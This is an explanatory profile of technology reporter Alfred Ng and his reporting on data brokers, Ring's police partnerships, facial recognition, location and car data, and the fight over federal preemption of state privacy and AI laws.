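# Alfred Ng's reporting on state AI bills, privacy law and surveillance technology

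## Who is Alfred Ng, and what does he cover?

Alfred Ng is an American technology reporter who writes about data privacy, surveillance and the politics of regulating both. He covered cybersecurity at CNET, a technology news and product site, then reported on privacy and surveillance at The Markup, a nonprofit investigative newsroom. In June 2022 he joined Politico, a Washington publication about politics and policy, to cover data privacy. By 2025 he was also covering artificial intelligence there. Congress and the states were by then arguing about AI much as they had about privacy, over who should write the rules and whether a federal law should override state laws.

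### Career

Ng worked on the student newspaper at Syracuse University, graduated in 2015, and joined the New York Daily News, where he had been an intern. Chris Roush, in *CNET hires Ng as a reporter in New York*, described him as the paper's associate engagement editor, who ran its social media accounts and also broke local stories. The Markup's staff profile describes him as a reporter covering police and crime. He probably did both. The crime reporting is more relevant to his later work, because companies sell much of the technology he went on to cover to the police, or to everyone else as protection against crime.

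CNET hired Ng as a general assignment reporter. He became a senior reporter there, covering cybersecurity and privacy, and hosted a daily podcast. Many readers use CNET to choose a product or find out what is wrong with one they already own, so privacy stories on such a site tend to start with the device.

The Markup's reporters investigate technology companies, often by gathering and analyzing data themselves, and publish for a general audience. Ng was an enterprise reporter there, which means he developed his own stories instead of following the day's events. His staff profile describes him as interested in technology's "side effects and how they can be addressed". The Markup also credited his reporting with debunking claims that technology reduces crime in neighborhoods and in schools that use facial recognition. This is a strong claim, and it comes from his employer. Shortly before he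 left in June 2022, his subjects included the family-tracking app Life360 and the companies that buy data from cars.

Politico's managing editor, Clea Benson, announced Ng's arrival in a memo reprinted by Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. He would start on June 28 and cover "the politics and policy battles around data privacy". Benson said this included how companies profit from consumers' information, how Congress was struggling to rein them in, and the worry that other governments were buying Americans' data. The memo, which did not mention AI, cited his earlier reporting on the market for cellphone location data and on how Amazon helped police build a surveillance network out of Ring doorbells.

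Politico runs a free website and Politico Pro, a subscription service for people who follow policy for a living. In *Our Approach to AI*, Politico Pro describes its product as a mix of journalism, expert analysis and professional tools, and says it aims to deliver "what experienced, influential professionals don't yet know". In June 2026, for instance, it held a briefing, *AI and Tech State of Play* (2026), where Politico reporters explained to subscribers the emerging federal rules on AI, children's privacy and chips.

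Data brokers are companies that collect and sell personal data about people who are mostly not their customers. For its 2021 article *The Little-Known Data Broker Industry Is Spending Big Bucks Lobbying Congress*, The Markup searched the Senate's database of lobbying disclosures. Its main finding was that the brokers' combined spending in 2020 rivaled that of individual giants such as Facebook and Google. The article introduces the industry to readers who have never heard of brokers such as LiveRamp or RELX.

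In August 2022, two months into his job at Politico, Ng wrote again about data brokers' lobbying, this time over the wording of one bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), which failed that year. RELX wanted looser limits on data sharing, arguing that the bill would hamper criminal investigations, and some brokers wanted clearer permission to use other companies' data for advertising, according to the extract in Pixel Envy's *Privacy Bill Triggers Lobbying Surge by Data Brokers*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group whose deputy director attacked the brokers in the article, listed it in EPIC's *POLITICO Pro* (2022) as a story for subscribers. Pro subscribers generally know what RELX is and want to find out who is trying to change which clause while they still have time to act.

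The blog Pixel Envy added its own jibe about brokers who seem thrilled to live in a police state. Ng opens more drily, writing that Congress had never been closer to a federal privacy law and that the brokers were spending heavily to shape it in their favor.

### Morning Tech and the move into AI

Morning Tech is Politico's newsletter on technology policy. An edition typically covers the previous day's news from Congress, the White House and the agencies, then lists the coming day's hearings and events. Its advertising gives a fair idea of who reads it. A project of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, sponsored the November 20, 2025 edition and used the space to urge Congress to reject a bill on app stores.

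Ng has contributed to Politico's Morning Tech newsletter, but the known appointments to run it went to other people. Brendan Bordelon, who was in charge when Ng arrived, had taken over in January 2022, according to *Bordelon to join Politico to anchor "Morning Tech" newsletter* (Ahmed, 2022). Mallory Culhane became the main writer in February 2023, according to *Culhane becomes Politico's Morning Tech writer* (Roush, 2023). Katherine Long got the job in October 2025, according to *Politico taps Long for tech team and Morning Tech newsletter* (Roush, 2025). An anchor does not write every edition, though. Less than a month after Long's appointment, Gabby Miller was the lead author of the November 20 edition, *For Saudi Arabia, data centers are the new oil* (2025), "with help from" Ng and four colleagues. Ng may well have led other editions in those years.

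The shared credit makes it hard to know what Ng wrote, because Miller did not mark which items he had worked on. One item in that edition concerned a draft executive order against state AI laws, and she credited Bordelon and Christine Mui with obtaining the draft. Ng's name on a newsletter is therefore much weaker evidence of his reporting than his name on an article.

His move into AI seems to have been gradual. In January 2023 he was still introduced as a privacy reporter. Two years later he was asking about AI directly. The Benton Institute's *Alfred Ng* page, which collects summaries of his work, includes an interview with Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist of both the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They discussed how existing consumer protection law already applies to AI and how chatbots could violate financial regulations. Meyer also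 talked about whether DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, was making government more efficient, which places the interview in 2025. The subject was close to his privacy reporting, since the FTC also polices how companies handle personal data.

As of November 20, 2025, Ng was on Politico's technology team and was one of eight people whose addresses Morning Tech listed for tips. He was not among the five journalists who spoke at the June 2026 briefing, but the panel was not a staff list, so his absence doesn't suggest that he had left.

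In January 2023, Ng sat on a panel about cybercrime journalism at Enigma, a security and privacy conference run by USENIX, an association of computing researchers and engineers. The other panelists were Joseph Menn of the Washington Post and Lily Hay Newman of WIRED, and Melanie Ensign of the firm Discernible moderated. According to USENIX's abstract, the panel's questions included what a journalist should do when a source has taken part in a crime, and what, if anything, a journalist owes to law enforcement, victims and the public. The abstract doesn't include the panelists' answers, so it doesn't show Ng's views. *USENIX Enigma 2023* (Handelman, 2023) links to a recording on USENIX's YouTube channel.

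### Who makes the rules on data and AI

Most of Ng's work at Politico relates to the lack of a comprehensive federal privacy law in the United States, one that would govern personal data across most industries. Existing federal rules cover particular sectors, such as health. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation came into effect in 2018, and countries in Asia and the Americas have partly copied it, while the United States has kept to a lighter, more market-oriented approach, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Congress has tried to pass a comprehensive law, but the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) failed in 2022 and its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, failed in 2024. In April 2026 House Republicans introduced another pair of bills to set a single national standard, which industry praised and state lawmakers and civil society groups criticized,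 according to Tech Policy Press' *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

Meanwhile the states have passed privacy laws of their own. Issue One's *Data Privacy Report* (2026) used lobbying records, hearing testimony and bill texts from seven states to argue that technology companies found statehouses easier to manage than Congress, because sessions are short, staffs are small and few people there understand the technology. According to the report, the companies and their trade groups designed a weak model of privacy law and spread it from state to state. This differs from the usual account, in which states stepped in to protect people whom Congress had neglected. Issue One is a campaign group with a case to make, but its argument is a useful warning against assuming that state laws are strict. The laws have also spread unevenly. In March 2026 Grande reported in *State Privacy & AI Watch*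 (2026) that the patchwork of state privacy laws was growing for the first time in nearly two years.

How strict such a law is depends heavily on two provisions. The first, data minimization, allows a company to collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose. A flashlight app, for example, could not collect its users' locations, even if it clearly disclosed that it did so, because it doesn't need them to work. Weaker laws let a company collect whatever data it wants as long as it tells people and, in some cases, lets them opt out.

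A private right of action is a provision that lets individuals, not only officials, sue over a breach of the law. Anyone whose data a company has mishandled can then go to court, and lawyers can bring a single case for thousands of people. Without the provision, enforcement depends on a state attorney general or a regulator with limited staff and other duties. Companies tend to resist a private right of action more than any other provision because it changes what a violation is likely to cost them.

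Federal preemption could affect all of this. It is the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. The power comes from the Constitution, but Congress decides how far to use it in each law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which overrides stricter state laws.

Three data brokers told Politico for Ng's 2022 article that they were pushing to stop states from passing privacy protections stronger than those Congress enacted, in a passage quoted by Techdirt's *Data Broker Lobbyists Descend On DC Pushing Loopholes In New Privacy Law* (2022). A bill that California legislators were debating in 2023 illustrates how this could affect residents. Bloomberg Law's *California Data Broker Bill Faces Increased Industry Opposition* (2023) described a single "delete button" on a state website that would let residents have their data deleted by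 all of the nearly 500 brokers registered there. If that bill became law and Congress then passed a privacy law with no deletion right, Californians would keep the button only if the federal law allowed stronger state protections. Otherwise they would lose it and might get nothing in exchange.

AI law has the same structure, with even less at the federal level. Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills but passed very few, as the law firm FKKS noted in *Everything You Need to Know About U.S. AI Legislation and Regulation*. The firm's one notable exception was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images, including deepfakes, posted without the subject's consent. States, by contrast, passed dozens of AI laws in 2025, according to Politico Pro's *AI laws surge in states as Trump signs executive order*. By July 1, 2026, more than half the states had together enacted over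 100 more in that year's term, according to Brennen (2026) in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*.

ADPPA would have replaced state privacy rules with federal ones, whereas the AI provision that House Republicans put into their budget package in May 2025 would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, as Axios (2025) reported. This moratorium would have put little or nothing in place of the state laws. Miller reported that November that President Trump defended overriding the states as essential to beating China. Many Democrats were wary of doing so without federal regulations in place, and a coalition of more than 250 groups asked Congress for both federal protections and state freedom to legislate.

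A president cannot preempt state law by order alone, and the draft that Bordelon and Mui obtained relied on federal agencies instead. It called for a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it would have restricted federal broadband money for states whose rules the administration considered too strict. It also directed the FTC to investigate whether the requirements of state AI laws violate the FTC Act, which the agency enforces. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider adopting a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Trump later signed an executive order. Fortune (2026) reported that, as of June 2026, the White House had given no indication that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order, and that legislators, including some Republicans, had introduced more state AI bills than the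 year before.

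## What did his reporting find about surveillance technology and the sale of personal data?

Ng did most of his reporting on surveillance technology at CNET and The Markup, before he turned to the laws meant to control it. The memo announcing his move to Politico credits him with the story about Ring doorbells and the police. The Markup's profile also credits him with reporting on facial recognition in schools and on crime in neighborhoods, which matches two CNET stories from early 2020. CNET published stories on shops, public housing and Ring's camera maps while he covered privacy there, but a colleague may have written them.

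### Facial recognition in schools, shops and public housing

After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the streaming media company RealNetworks offered its facial recognition system, SAFR, free to schools across the US and Canada. Thousands of schools showed interest and dozens started using it. CNET's *Facial recognition in schools* (2020) looked at whether such a system could stop a shooting. The most damaging evidence came from Mike Vance, who ran product management for SAFR. He said that "you have to know who you're looking out for" and that most school shooters are not people a school would have thought to look for.

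The operator of a face recognition system starts with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people it wants to find. The software converts each photograph into a set of numbers representing the face, does the same for every face that passes the camera, and calculates how similar the numbers are. If the similarity score is above a set threshold, the software alerts staff. SAFR gives expelled students as an example of people a school might put on its watchlist.

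A false match occurs when two different people's numbers are similar enough to pass the threshold. Bad lighting, an odd angle or an old photograph can all cause one. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches, but the system then misses more of the people who are on the watchlist. False matches also increase with the number of comparisons. Suppose a school has 100 people on its watchlist, 1,000 people pass the camera each day, and the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in 10,000. That makes 100,000 comparisons and about ten false alerts a day. Genuine alerts would be much rarer, so staff would probably learn to ignore all alerts.

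*Here's What Happens When We Allow Facial Recognition Technology in Our Schools*, by the ACLU, a civil liberties group, cites a test of the technology on members of Congress that produced 28 false matches. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of color, who made up 20% of Congress. The ACLU expects accuracy to be even more doubtful for children, because their faces change quickly as they grow.

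Vance's objection would apply even if the software never made a mistake. Student Privacy Compass' *A Closer Look* notes that the vast majority of school shooters are current or former students, whom the system is unlikely to flag, and that most attacks are over too quickly for an alert to help much.

New York later banned facial recognition in its schools. The New York Civil Liberties Union had sued the state education department in 2020 over a system in Lockport, near Buffalo, and schools' use of the technology had been on hold since that year, according to Education Week (2023). The assessment behind the ban found that the technology "may only offer the appearance of safer schools", according to Biometric Update's *Safety, privacy professionals caution against facial recognition in US schools*. CNET's story may have added to the pressure, but the lawsuit probably mattered much more.

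Watchlists make more sense in shops, because shoplifters often come back, but deciding who goes on them is difficult. In March 2019 CNET reported on retailers that share their watchlists, a story that Techdirt discussed in *Facial Recognition Tech Now Capable Of Getting You Kicked Out*. A person whom one shop accuses of stealing can be unwelcome in shops they have never visited, even without a conviction, and so can anyone who looks enough like them. According to the ACLU of Maine, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's system included people whom its own staff had accused of shoplifting, along with photographs from police alerts.

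SAFR has since moved into this market. In July 2026, Biometric Update's *Grocery Outlet stores deploy SAFR facial recognition to ID suspected shoplifters* reported that the system can keep images of ordinary shoppers for up to 30 days and images of "subjects of interest" for up to 12 months, sometimes longer. SAFR's president said the company had never shared shoppers' information with a government agency.

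Tenants in public housing can't go elsewhere as easily as shoppers can. In December 2019, eight members of Congress asked the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) to review its policies on facial recognition, according to *Wyden, Colleagues Demand HUD Review Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2019), from Senator Ron Wyden's office. In June 2020, CNET reported that HUD did not monitor how public housing authorities used the technology. The American Genius' *Should HUD allow facial recognition use in public housing?* took this to mean that the authorities could use it on tenants "totally unchecked". That goes a bit far, since cities and states can have their own rules, but HUD could hardly correct misuse without monitoring for it.

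The technology was available in public housing in 13 cities by 2023, according to a Washington Post count cited by Tech Brew (2023). Six of those cities planned to use it for purposes including spotting banned visitors, helping the police and monitoring lease violations. A false match could therefore lead to someone losing their home. In December 2025, five and a half years after CNET's report, HUD told Congress's audit agency, the GAO, that it would write guidance on permitted uses, renters' consent and accuracy, but it gave no date for doing so.

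Most of the other rules concern the police. The ACLU of Maine counts at least 20 cities and 15 states that have banned or restricted police use of facial recognition. While at The Markup, Ng reported that officers had found loopholes in the city bans. Even a strict ban on police use doesn't cover private businesses such as grocery stores.

### Ring's partnerships with the police

Amazon bought the doorbell company Ring in 2018 for a reported $1 billion. In June 2019, CNET's *Amazon's helping police build a surveillance network with Ring doorbells* found that more than 50 police departments had signed partnerships with Ring over the previous two years. Each department got an online dashboard where officers could outline an area on a map, choose a time, and ask Ring owners in that area for footage. If an owner refused, the police needed a subpoena to get the video from Ring.

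In return, police departments promoted the cameras. In several cities, Ring donated one camera for every 20 people who signed up for its neighborhood app. Hammond, Indiana, and Ring split the cost of $37,500 in discounts, and the city sold 500 cameras in about a week. Storing video required a subscription of at least $3 a month, so CNET calculated that 600 new subscribers would repay Ring's share in less than a year.

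Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that the arrangement also avoided a public debate. A police department that wanted to put its own cameras on every street might have to explain the plan and the cost to the city council, but residents can buy doorbells for themselves without anyone's approval. Eric Piza, a criminologist at John Jay College, thought a Ring owner might consider the arrangement "a fair trade-off", though he also worried about police acting in a company's interest.

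In Bloomfield, New Jersey, the head of the detective bureau told CNET that most of his ten or so recent requests had gone unanswered. People were much more cooperative when officers then knocked on their doors. A lawyer at the ACLU of Southern California argued that few people feel free to refuse an officer on their doorstep. Houston had required winners of free cameras to agree to hand over footage on request. Ring said it did not support such conditions and was contacting its partners to remove them, the story's clearest immediate result.

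In December 2019, CNET reported on public documents from police in Rolling Meadows, Illinois, that revealed a heat map of Ring cameras, although Amazon had said police didn't know which homes had them. When officers zoomed in far enough, light circles appeared around individual locations, which would make it easier to know which doors to knock on. Ring replied that the map showed approximate density and that zooming in would not provide actual locations. The company had removed the feature that July, according to Engadget's *Ring gave police a detailed map of area doorbell installations* (2019). Rolling Meadows police said they had not used it. By then Ring had 631 police partners.

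Ring's main argument for all this was safety. Dave Limp, Amazon's hardware chief, said in September 2019 that adding Ring to a neighborhood reduces crime. CNET tested the claim in March 2020, when Ring had more than 1,000 partners. CNET obtained property crime figures from three of the earliest police partners and compared monthly theft rates for the 12 months before and after each partnership. The effect was minimal, according to the passage quoted in Techdirt's *Ring Continues To Insist Its Cameras Reduce Crime*. Property crime in Green Bay, Wisconsin, fell 6% in 2019, but a police commander there said "there's no causation with the Ring partnership". Reason's *Ring's Expanding Public-Private Panopticon Doesn't Actually Stop Crime* noted that some cities without partnerships had similar falls.

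The Markup says Ng debunked claims of this kind, which is fair if it means that the companies lacked good evidence for them. NBC separately found that about a quarter of the police agencies it spoke to believed the cameras deterred crime, but none had data linking a fall in crime to Ring, as Euronews (2020) reported. In the schools case, the vendor conceded that it lacked good evidence.

The cameras may still reduce crime, however. Thefts rise and fall anyway, so a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed in figures from three places over two years. CNET also compared crime before and after the police signed up, but residents can buy a doorbell at any time, and in Bloomfield they had bought plenty before the police got involved. The comparison is therefore a better test of the partnerships than of the cameras.

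Later evidence is mixed. Scientific American's *Do Video Doorbells Really Prevent Crime?* reported very little published data on doorbells, and said data gathered for an MIT project suggested little or no effect in Los Angeles. Research on other cameras is more favorable, mainly where someone is watching the screens. WBUR (2025) cited a 2020 Urban Institute study that found cameras reduce property crime, especially vehicle theft. A doorbell that nobody is watching may do less, though its footage can still help solve a crime.

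### The Larkin case and the law-enforcement exemption

On March 7, 2023, Politico published Ng's story about a Ring customer who was not in control of his videos, although Ring had told CNET in 2019 that its customers "are in control of their videos". eDiscovery Today's *Home Surveillance Cameras May Have a Data Privacy Loophole* (2023) confirms Ng's byline and summarizes the story's opening. Michael Larkin, a business owner in Hamilton, Ohio, had 21 Ring cameras in and around his home and business. In the week of Thanksgiving 2022, local police who were investigating a neighbor over drugs phoned him and asked for video of suspicious activity between 5 and 7 p.m. on one night in October.

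Larkin cooperated and sent clips of a car that had driven past more than 12 times in those two hours. The police then asked for footage from the whole day. About a week later, Ring told Larkin, who was not the suspect, that it had received a warrant signed by a local judge and would have to provide the video whether he agreed or not. According to Slashdot's *The Privacy Loophole in Your Doorbell*, the judge had given officers access to footage from all of Larkin's cameras, including the ones inside his home.

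The police could do this because Ring stores its customers' recordings on its own servers. They served the warrant on the company, which had little reason to contest a warrant for recordings of one customer's living room. If Larkin had kept the only copy on a disk at home, officers would have had to bring the warrant to him, and he would at least have known about the search as it happened.

A privacy law would not necessarily have helped him. Such laws mostly regulate what companies do with data for their own purposes, such as advertising or resale. They generally include a law-enforcement exemption for disclosures made in response to a warrant, subpoena or other legal demand. A customer may have the right under such a law to stop a company from selling a video, but not from giving it to the police.

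There is a good reason for the exemption, since a suspect could otherwise use a privacy law to block an investigation that a judge had approved. Its defenders usually argue that the Fourth Amendment already limits the police by requiring a warrant to rest on probable cause and to describe what officers may search. That argument depends on judges keeping warrants narrow. In Larkin's case, the police were investigating a neighbor's activity outside, and it is hard to see why they needed video from inside Larkin's house.

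Legislators could limit the damage without abolishing the exemption. For example, they could require companies to delete footage sooner, so there is less to disclose, or to give owners time to object before handing it over. Police might oppose earlier deletion because it would also destroy some useful evidence.

Ring's policy on voluntary requests has changed several times since. Amazon told Senator Ed Markey in a 2022 letter that more than 2,000 police departments could ask for footage through the Neighbors app. Ring also defended giving footage to the authorities in emergencies, when the law permits disclosure without delay. The company later ended requests through the app, though Ifrah Law pointed out that police could still get a warrant. Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, who had left in 2023, reversed that decision after he returned in 2025, according to WBUR.

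Ring then made deals with two police suppliers, Axon and Flock Safety. Video would pass directly from Ring's servers to the supplier and then to the police, which preserves a record of who has handled the evidence, according to *Smile, You're on Neighborhood Watch*. During the Super Bowl in February 2026, Ring advertised Search Party, an AI feature that searches a neighborhood's cameras for lost pets. Many viewers found it creepy, and some canceled their subscriptions. Amelyn Ng recounts in *Seeing Like a Doorbell* that Ring dropped the Flock partnership soon afterwards, citing a lack of time and resources, but kept Community Requests, the feature through which police ask owners for video. Owners can turn these requests off, but that would not have protected Larkin, because a warrant doesn't depend on the owner's settings.

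### Location data from phones and cars

At The Markup, Ng and the data journalist Jon Keegan investigated companies that buy and sell records of people's movements. Over about two months in late 2021, they identified 47 companies in an industry worth roughly $12 billion, according to The Markup's *Meet the App That Is Selling Families’ Location Data* (2021). That December they reported that the family-tracking app Life360 was selling the locations of children and families to about a dozen data brokers. The app had 33 million users, according to the extract in Pixel Envy's *Life360 Is Selling Precise Location Data*.

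A location record can consist of just a code for the phone, a pair of coordinates and a time. The phone sends it to Life360 so that a parent can see where a child is. Life360 could sell it to a broker such as X-Mode, one of its customers. X-Mode could combine it with records from other apps and sell it to a buyer that has no relationship with the family and that the family has probably never heard of. The Markup also identified 107 apps that had sold data to X-Mode in 2018 and 2019.

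Ng also reported that brokers were moving to methods that are harder to detect as Apple and Google tried to stop them. Researchers can find a broker's code inside an app, but they can't detect the sale from the phone if the app's developer sends the records from its own servers to the broker's.

The Life360 story soon led the company to say, in January 2022, that it would stop selling precise location data to most of its customers. It made an exception for Arity, a driving-analysis company owned by the insurer Allstate. Arity confirmed to The Markup (2022) that it used precise locations for features such as crash detection, and said the terms of its partnership with Life360 had not changed. Life360's chief executive, Chris Hulls, said the company did not share users' private information with insurers in ways that could affect users' rates. The Markup reported that regulators also approached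 Life360 about its data sales.

Keegan and Ng turned next to cars. The Markup's *Who Is Collecting Data from Your Car?* (2022) appeared on July 27, a month after Ng had left, and FlowingData's *Where the data from your car flows* (2022) credits it to both men. They identified 37 companies in the car data business. When a driver opens the door, sensors send a record of this to the car's computer, followed by data showing that someone is in the driver's seat, the cabin temperature and the start of the trip. The car sends this data to the manufacturer over a cellular connection, along with its location, speed and braking during the trip.

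The manufacturer can then pass the data to a "vehicle data hub". Each carmaker records data differently, so the hub converts data from many of them to a common format and offers it to customers such as insurers, advertisers and city planners. Some customers get only totals or analysis, while others connect their own software to the hub's data. High Mobility, one of the hubs, listed 660 possible data points, including driver fatigue and heart rate. Its founder said that perhaps half were really available, and that the company only linked cars to services, with users' consent, and did not collect the data itself.

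Keegan and Ng relied largely on the companies' marketing and investor materials for this story, as The Markup disclosed. Such documents are better evidence of what a company wants to sell than of how much it sells, because a young company has an incentive to look big to investors. The hub Wejo claimed to cover one in every 28 vehicles in the US, with locations accurate to three meters, but its revenue in the first quarter of 2022 was $568,000, against a loss of $40 million. Otonomo, which claimed 50 million vehicles, took in just over $1 million. Analysts were predicting a market worth $300 billion to $800 billion by 2030. These figures, all reported in the article, suggest that collecting the data was much easier than finding people to pay for it.

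Several companies replied that their data was anonymous or that drivers had consented. Bennett Cyphers, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, disputed that individual location records are anonymous. Even without a name, records of a car that spends every night outside one house and every working day outside one office identify its driver fairly well. Cyphers thought companies could publish combined data safely, but that doing so would be difficult. The news site Motherboard had already found precise data on individual vehicles in free samples on Otonomo's website in 2021. A California BMW owner later sued Otonomo, saying he had never agreed to the data collection. The company argued that he had given the carmaker permission, and that tracking a vehicle is not the same as tracking a person.

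Consent is harder to manage in a car than on a phone. Apple and Google let users refuse location access to a particular app, but most cars had no similar control in 2022. Verisk said it gave insurers data for setting premiums only after the consumer had consented. Cyphers argued that agreeing to share a location for navigation should not allow the carmaker to sell it to a data broker.

### Health, pregnancy and clinic visits

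In one of his last stories at The Markup, Ng reported that Facebook received information about appointments parents scheduled for their children on the website of Nemours, a children's health system. The story was part of a series on the Meta Pixel, code that website owners install to measure their advertising and that sends Facebook data on visitors' actions. A year earlier, according to his story list at The Markup, he had reported researchers' finding that hundreds of preinstalled apps on Android phones could access a log containing sensitive Covid contact-tracing information. In both cases, an ordinary website or phone gave another company's software access to the information without a data broker.

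The Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, the month Ng moved to Politico, so data about pregnancy could now be useful to prosecutors as well as advertisers. That August, Politico reported that data brokers were resisting pressure from lawmakers to stop collecting information on pregnant people. A broker that sells a list of expectant parents to a baby clothes advertiser can't be sure what the next buyer will do with it.

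Politico reported in February 2024 that, according to an investigation by Senator Wyden, an anti-abortion group had used location data from the broker Near Intelligence to target ads at people who had visited any of about 600 Planned Parenthood locations. The advertiser draws a boundary around a clinic, uses the broker's data to identify phones that have been inside it, and sends ads to those phones, without needing medical records. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers clinics and insurers, so it protected the clinics' records of visits but not the location data from visitors' phones.

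## How did he report the contest over privacy law in Congress and the states?

Ng joined Politico in the month Congress took up the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which got further than any earlier comprehensive privacy bill. Representatives Frank Pallone, a Democrat, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, introduced it on June 21, 2022, with support from Republican Senator Roger Wicker, according to Lawfare. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it.

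### ADPPA and the data brokers

ADPPA would have let companies collect, use or transfer personal data only when reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide something the person had asked for, or for one of a list of permitted purposes, such as preventing fraud. Sensitive data, including health, biometric and location data, would have had tighter limits. The bill would have banned targeted advertising to anyone under 17 and prohibited companies from using data to discriminate. Companies would also have had to assess the possible harms of their algorithms, and individuals could have sued. Data brokers would have had to register and join a "Do Not Collect" system that let people opt out. Most of these provisions reappear in EPIC's *A Proposed Compromise* (2023), which adapts the bill for the states.

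ADPPA would also have overridden many state privacy laws. Gizmodo reported that some Democrats thought it too weak, especially those from California, whose residents already had the country's strongest protections, while some Republicans thought it too burdensome for companies. EPIC considered it stronger than any state law then in force, including California's, and supported it even though it would override many of those laws. Forty-eight advocacy groups urged House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, to pass it, according to *Stakeholders indicate stances on proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act* from IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy.

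Ng's August 2022 story covered data brokers, another group that wanted changes. According to Techdirt, the brokers had already won an exemption for "de-identified" data in the House version and were asking for more. Michael Lamb, the chief privacy officer of RELX, which shares data with the police, told Politico that if everyone could opt out, criminals could too. Techdirt replied that the police could get a warrant. But a warrant is little help to investigators who don't yet know whom they are looking for, which is when a database covering nearly everyone is most useful. Lamb's argument is a good one for an exception for investigations, but it doesn't justify selling the same data to advertisers.

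Politico found that brokers spent 11% more on lobbying in the second quarter of 2022 than a year earlier. The story's headline called this a surge, which overstates the increase. ADPPA's sponsors published a draft in June and introduced the bill nine days before the quarter ended, so the brokers had probably spent most of the money before there was a text to lobby on.

### A federal bill becomes a state template

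ADPPA died when that Congress ended in January 2023. Ng reported the following month that privacy advocates were taking the bill to the states. According to IAPP (2023), they were urging legislators to follow ADPPA closely, and 16 states had already proposed privacy bills that year. Shelli Yoder, a Democratic state senator in Indiana, said ADPPA's failure "put us in a position of needing to do something". David Edmonson of TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, complained that Congress's inaction was "allowing a patchwork of state laws to grow".

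EPIC adapted a bill that would have overridden state laws into a model for state legislation, which it published the same week as Ng's article. EPIC's version cut the preemption clause, which had no use in a state law, and dropped the "Do Not Collect" system to spare state attorneys general the work. It also removed individuals' right to sue small businesses. It narrowed the fraud exception to cover only fraud against the company holding the data, which would probably have excluded a broker such as RELX that collects data to help other people's investigations.

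EPIC said this wasn't the bill it would have written from scratch. The bill's advantage was that both parties in Congress had already negotiated the main compromises. Massachusetts legislators had introduced a version in both chambers in January, one of three competing privacy bills there, according to Byte Back (2023). An Illinois representative introduced another on February 17, according to JD Supra. By March 2024, legislatures in Maryland, Maine and Vermont were considering similar bills, according to EPIC's *Law360* (2024).

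Industry already had its own template, the Virginia model, which Ng had investigated before he left The Markup. Virginia's 2021 law relies on disclosure and opt-outs instead of data minimization, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Feathers and Ng reported in *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation* (2022) that the law's sponsor, Dave Marsden, said an Amazon lobbyist had written the first draft. Marsden defended this by saying that "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything". In Utah, a lawyer for technology companies in California phoned state senator Kirk Cullimore, suggested a business-friendly law and sent him some wording for it. "I introduced the bill as that," Cullimore said. Utah's governor signed it in March 2022.

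Feathers and Ng reviewed hearings, public comments and lobbying records in all 31 states that had considered privacy bills since 2021. They counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms representing Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and two industry groups while those bills were before the legislatures. Many states don't require lobbyists to disclose which bills they work on, so some of the 445 may have spent their time on other subjects. Missing records in several states, on the other hand, lowered the count. Colorado is a clearer example of lobbying on privacy, because the five companies' 15 lobbyists there reported working on the privacy bill itself.

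Legislators also heard from the same company more often than the number of lobbyists suggests. In Alaska, Microsoft commented on a privacy bill, and so did a trade group it had founded and four others it belonged to. Feathers and Ng acknowledged that nobody could measure how much the lobbying had changed the laws, so their best evidence of influence is what Marsden and Cullimore told them about who wrote the bills.

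The industry's template spread much further than EPIC's. By the end of 2024, 19 states had comprehensive privacy laws, and the vast majority closely followed the model that Amazon and others had drafted, according to EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund (2025). They gave nearly half the laws an F. Indiana, Yoder's state, passed its law two months after Ng's article and got the same failing score as Virginia. Montana got a D, the best grade among the reliably Republican states, which fits the headline of Ng's June 2023 article, *How Montana Passed the Strongest Privacy Law Among Red States*. EPIC, which helped grade the laws, had written a competing bill, but the laws' lack of a right to sue is not in dispute. Maryland was the main exception, passing a law in 2024 with strong data minimization rules and a ban on selling sensitive data.

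### Maine's two bills

Maine's legislature had to choose between the two templates. Maggie O'Neil, a Democratic representative, sponsored LD 1977, which was largely modeled on ADPPA, according to StateScoop's *Maine fails to pass ambitious consumer data privacy act*. EPIC helped her refine it. Lisa Keim, a Republican senator, sponsored LD 1973, based on the laws of Virginia and Connecticut. In *Laboratories of Capture* (2026), Issue One's study of state privacy lobbying, Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland found that lobbyists for Meta and the cable company Charter worked with Keim on the first draft.

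O'Neil's bill let a company process and transfer data only when "strictly necessary" to provide a service to the customer, according to Bangor Daily News (2024). Keim's allowed what was "adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary". Under the Connecticut law that Keim's bill followed, the data had to be necessary for a purpose the company had disclosed, so a boot shop that disclosed advertising as a purpose could collect the data it needed for advertising. Under O'Neil's bill, the shop could generally collect only what it needed to sell and deliver the boots.

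O'Neil's bill originally let residents sue companies, while Keim's followed laws that leave enforcement to the attorney general. Democrats on the Judiciary Committee removed the right to sue from O'Neil's bill as a compromise, according to Bangor Daily News (2024), so the attorney general would have enforced either bill. The main remaining difference between the two was data minimization.

The compromise did not satisfy L.L.Bean, the Maine outdoor clothing retailer, which had opposed the bill in its *Testimony In Opposition to LD 1977* (2023). Politico covered the company's role, but IAPP's summary names no reporter, so the article may not be Ng's. L.L.Bean said it objected "as a longtime retailer that needs customer data for analytics and advertising".

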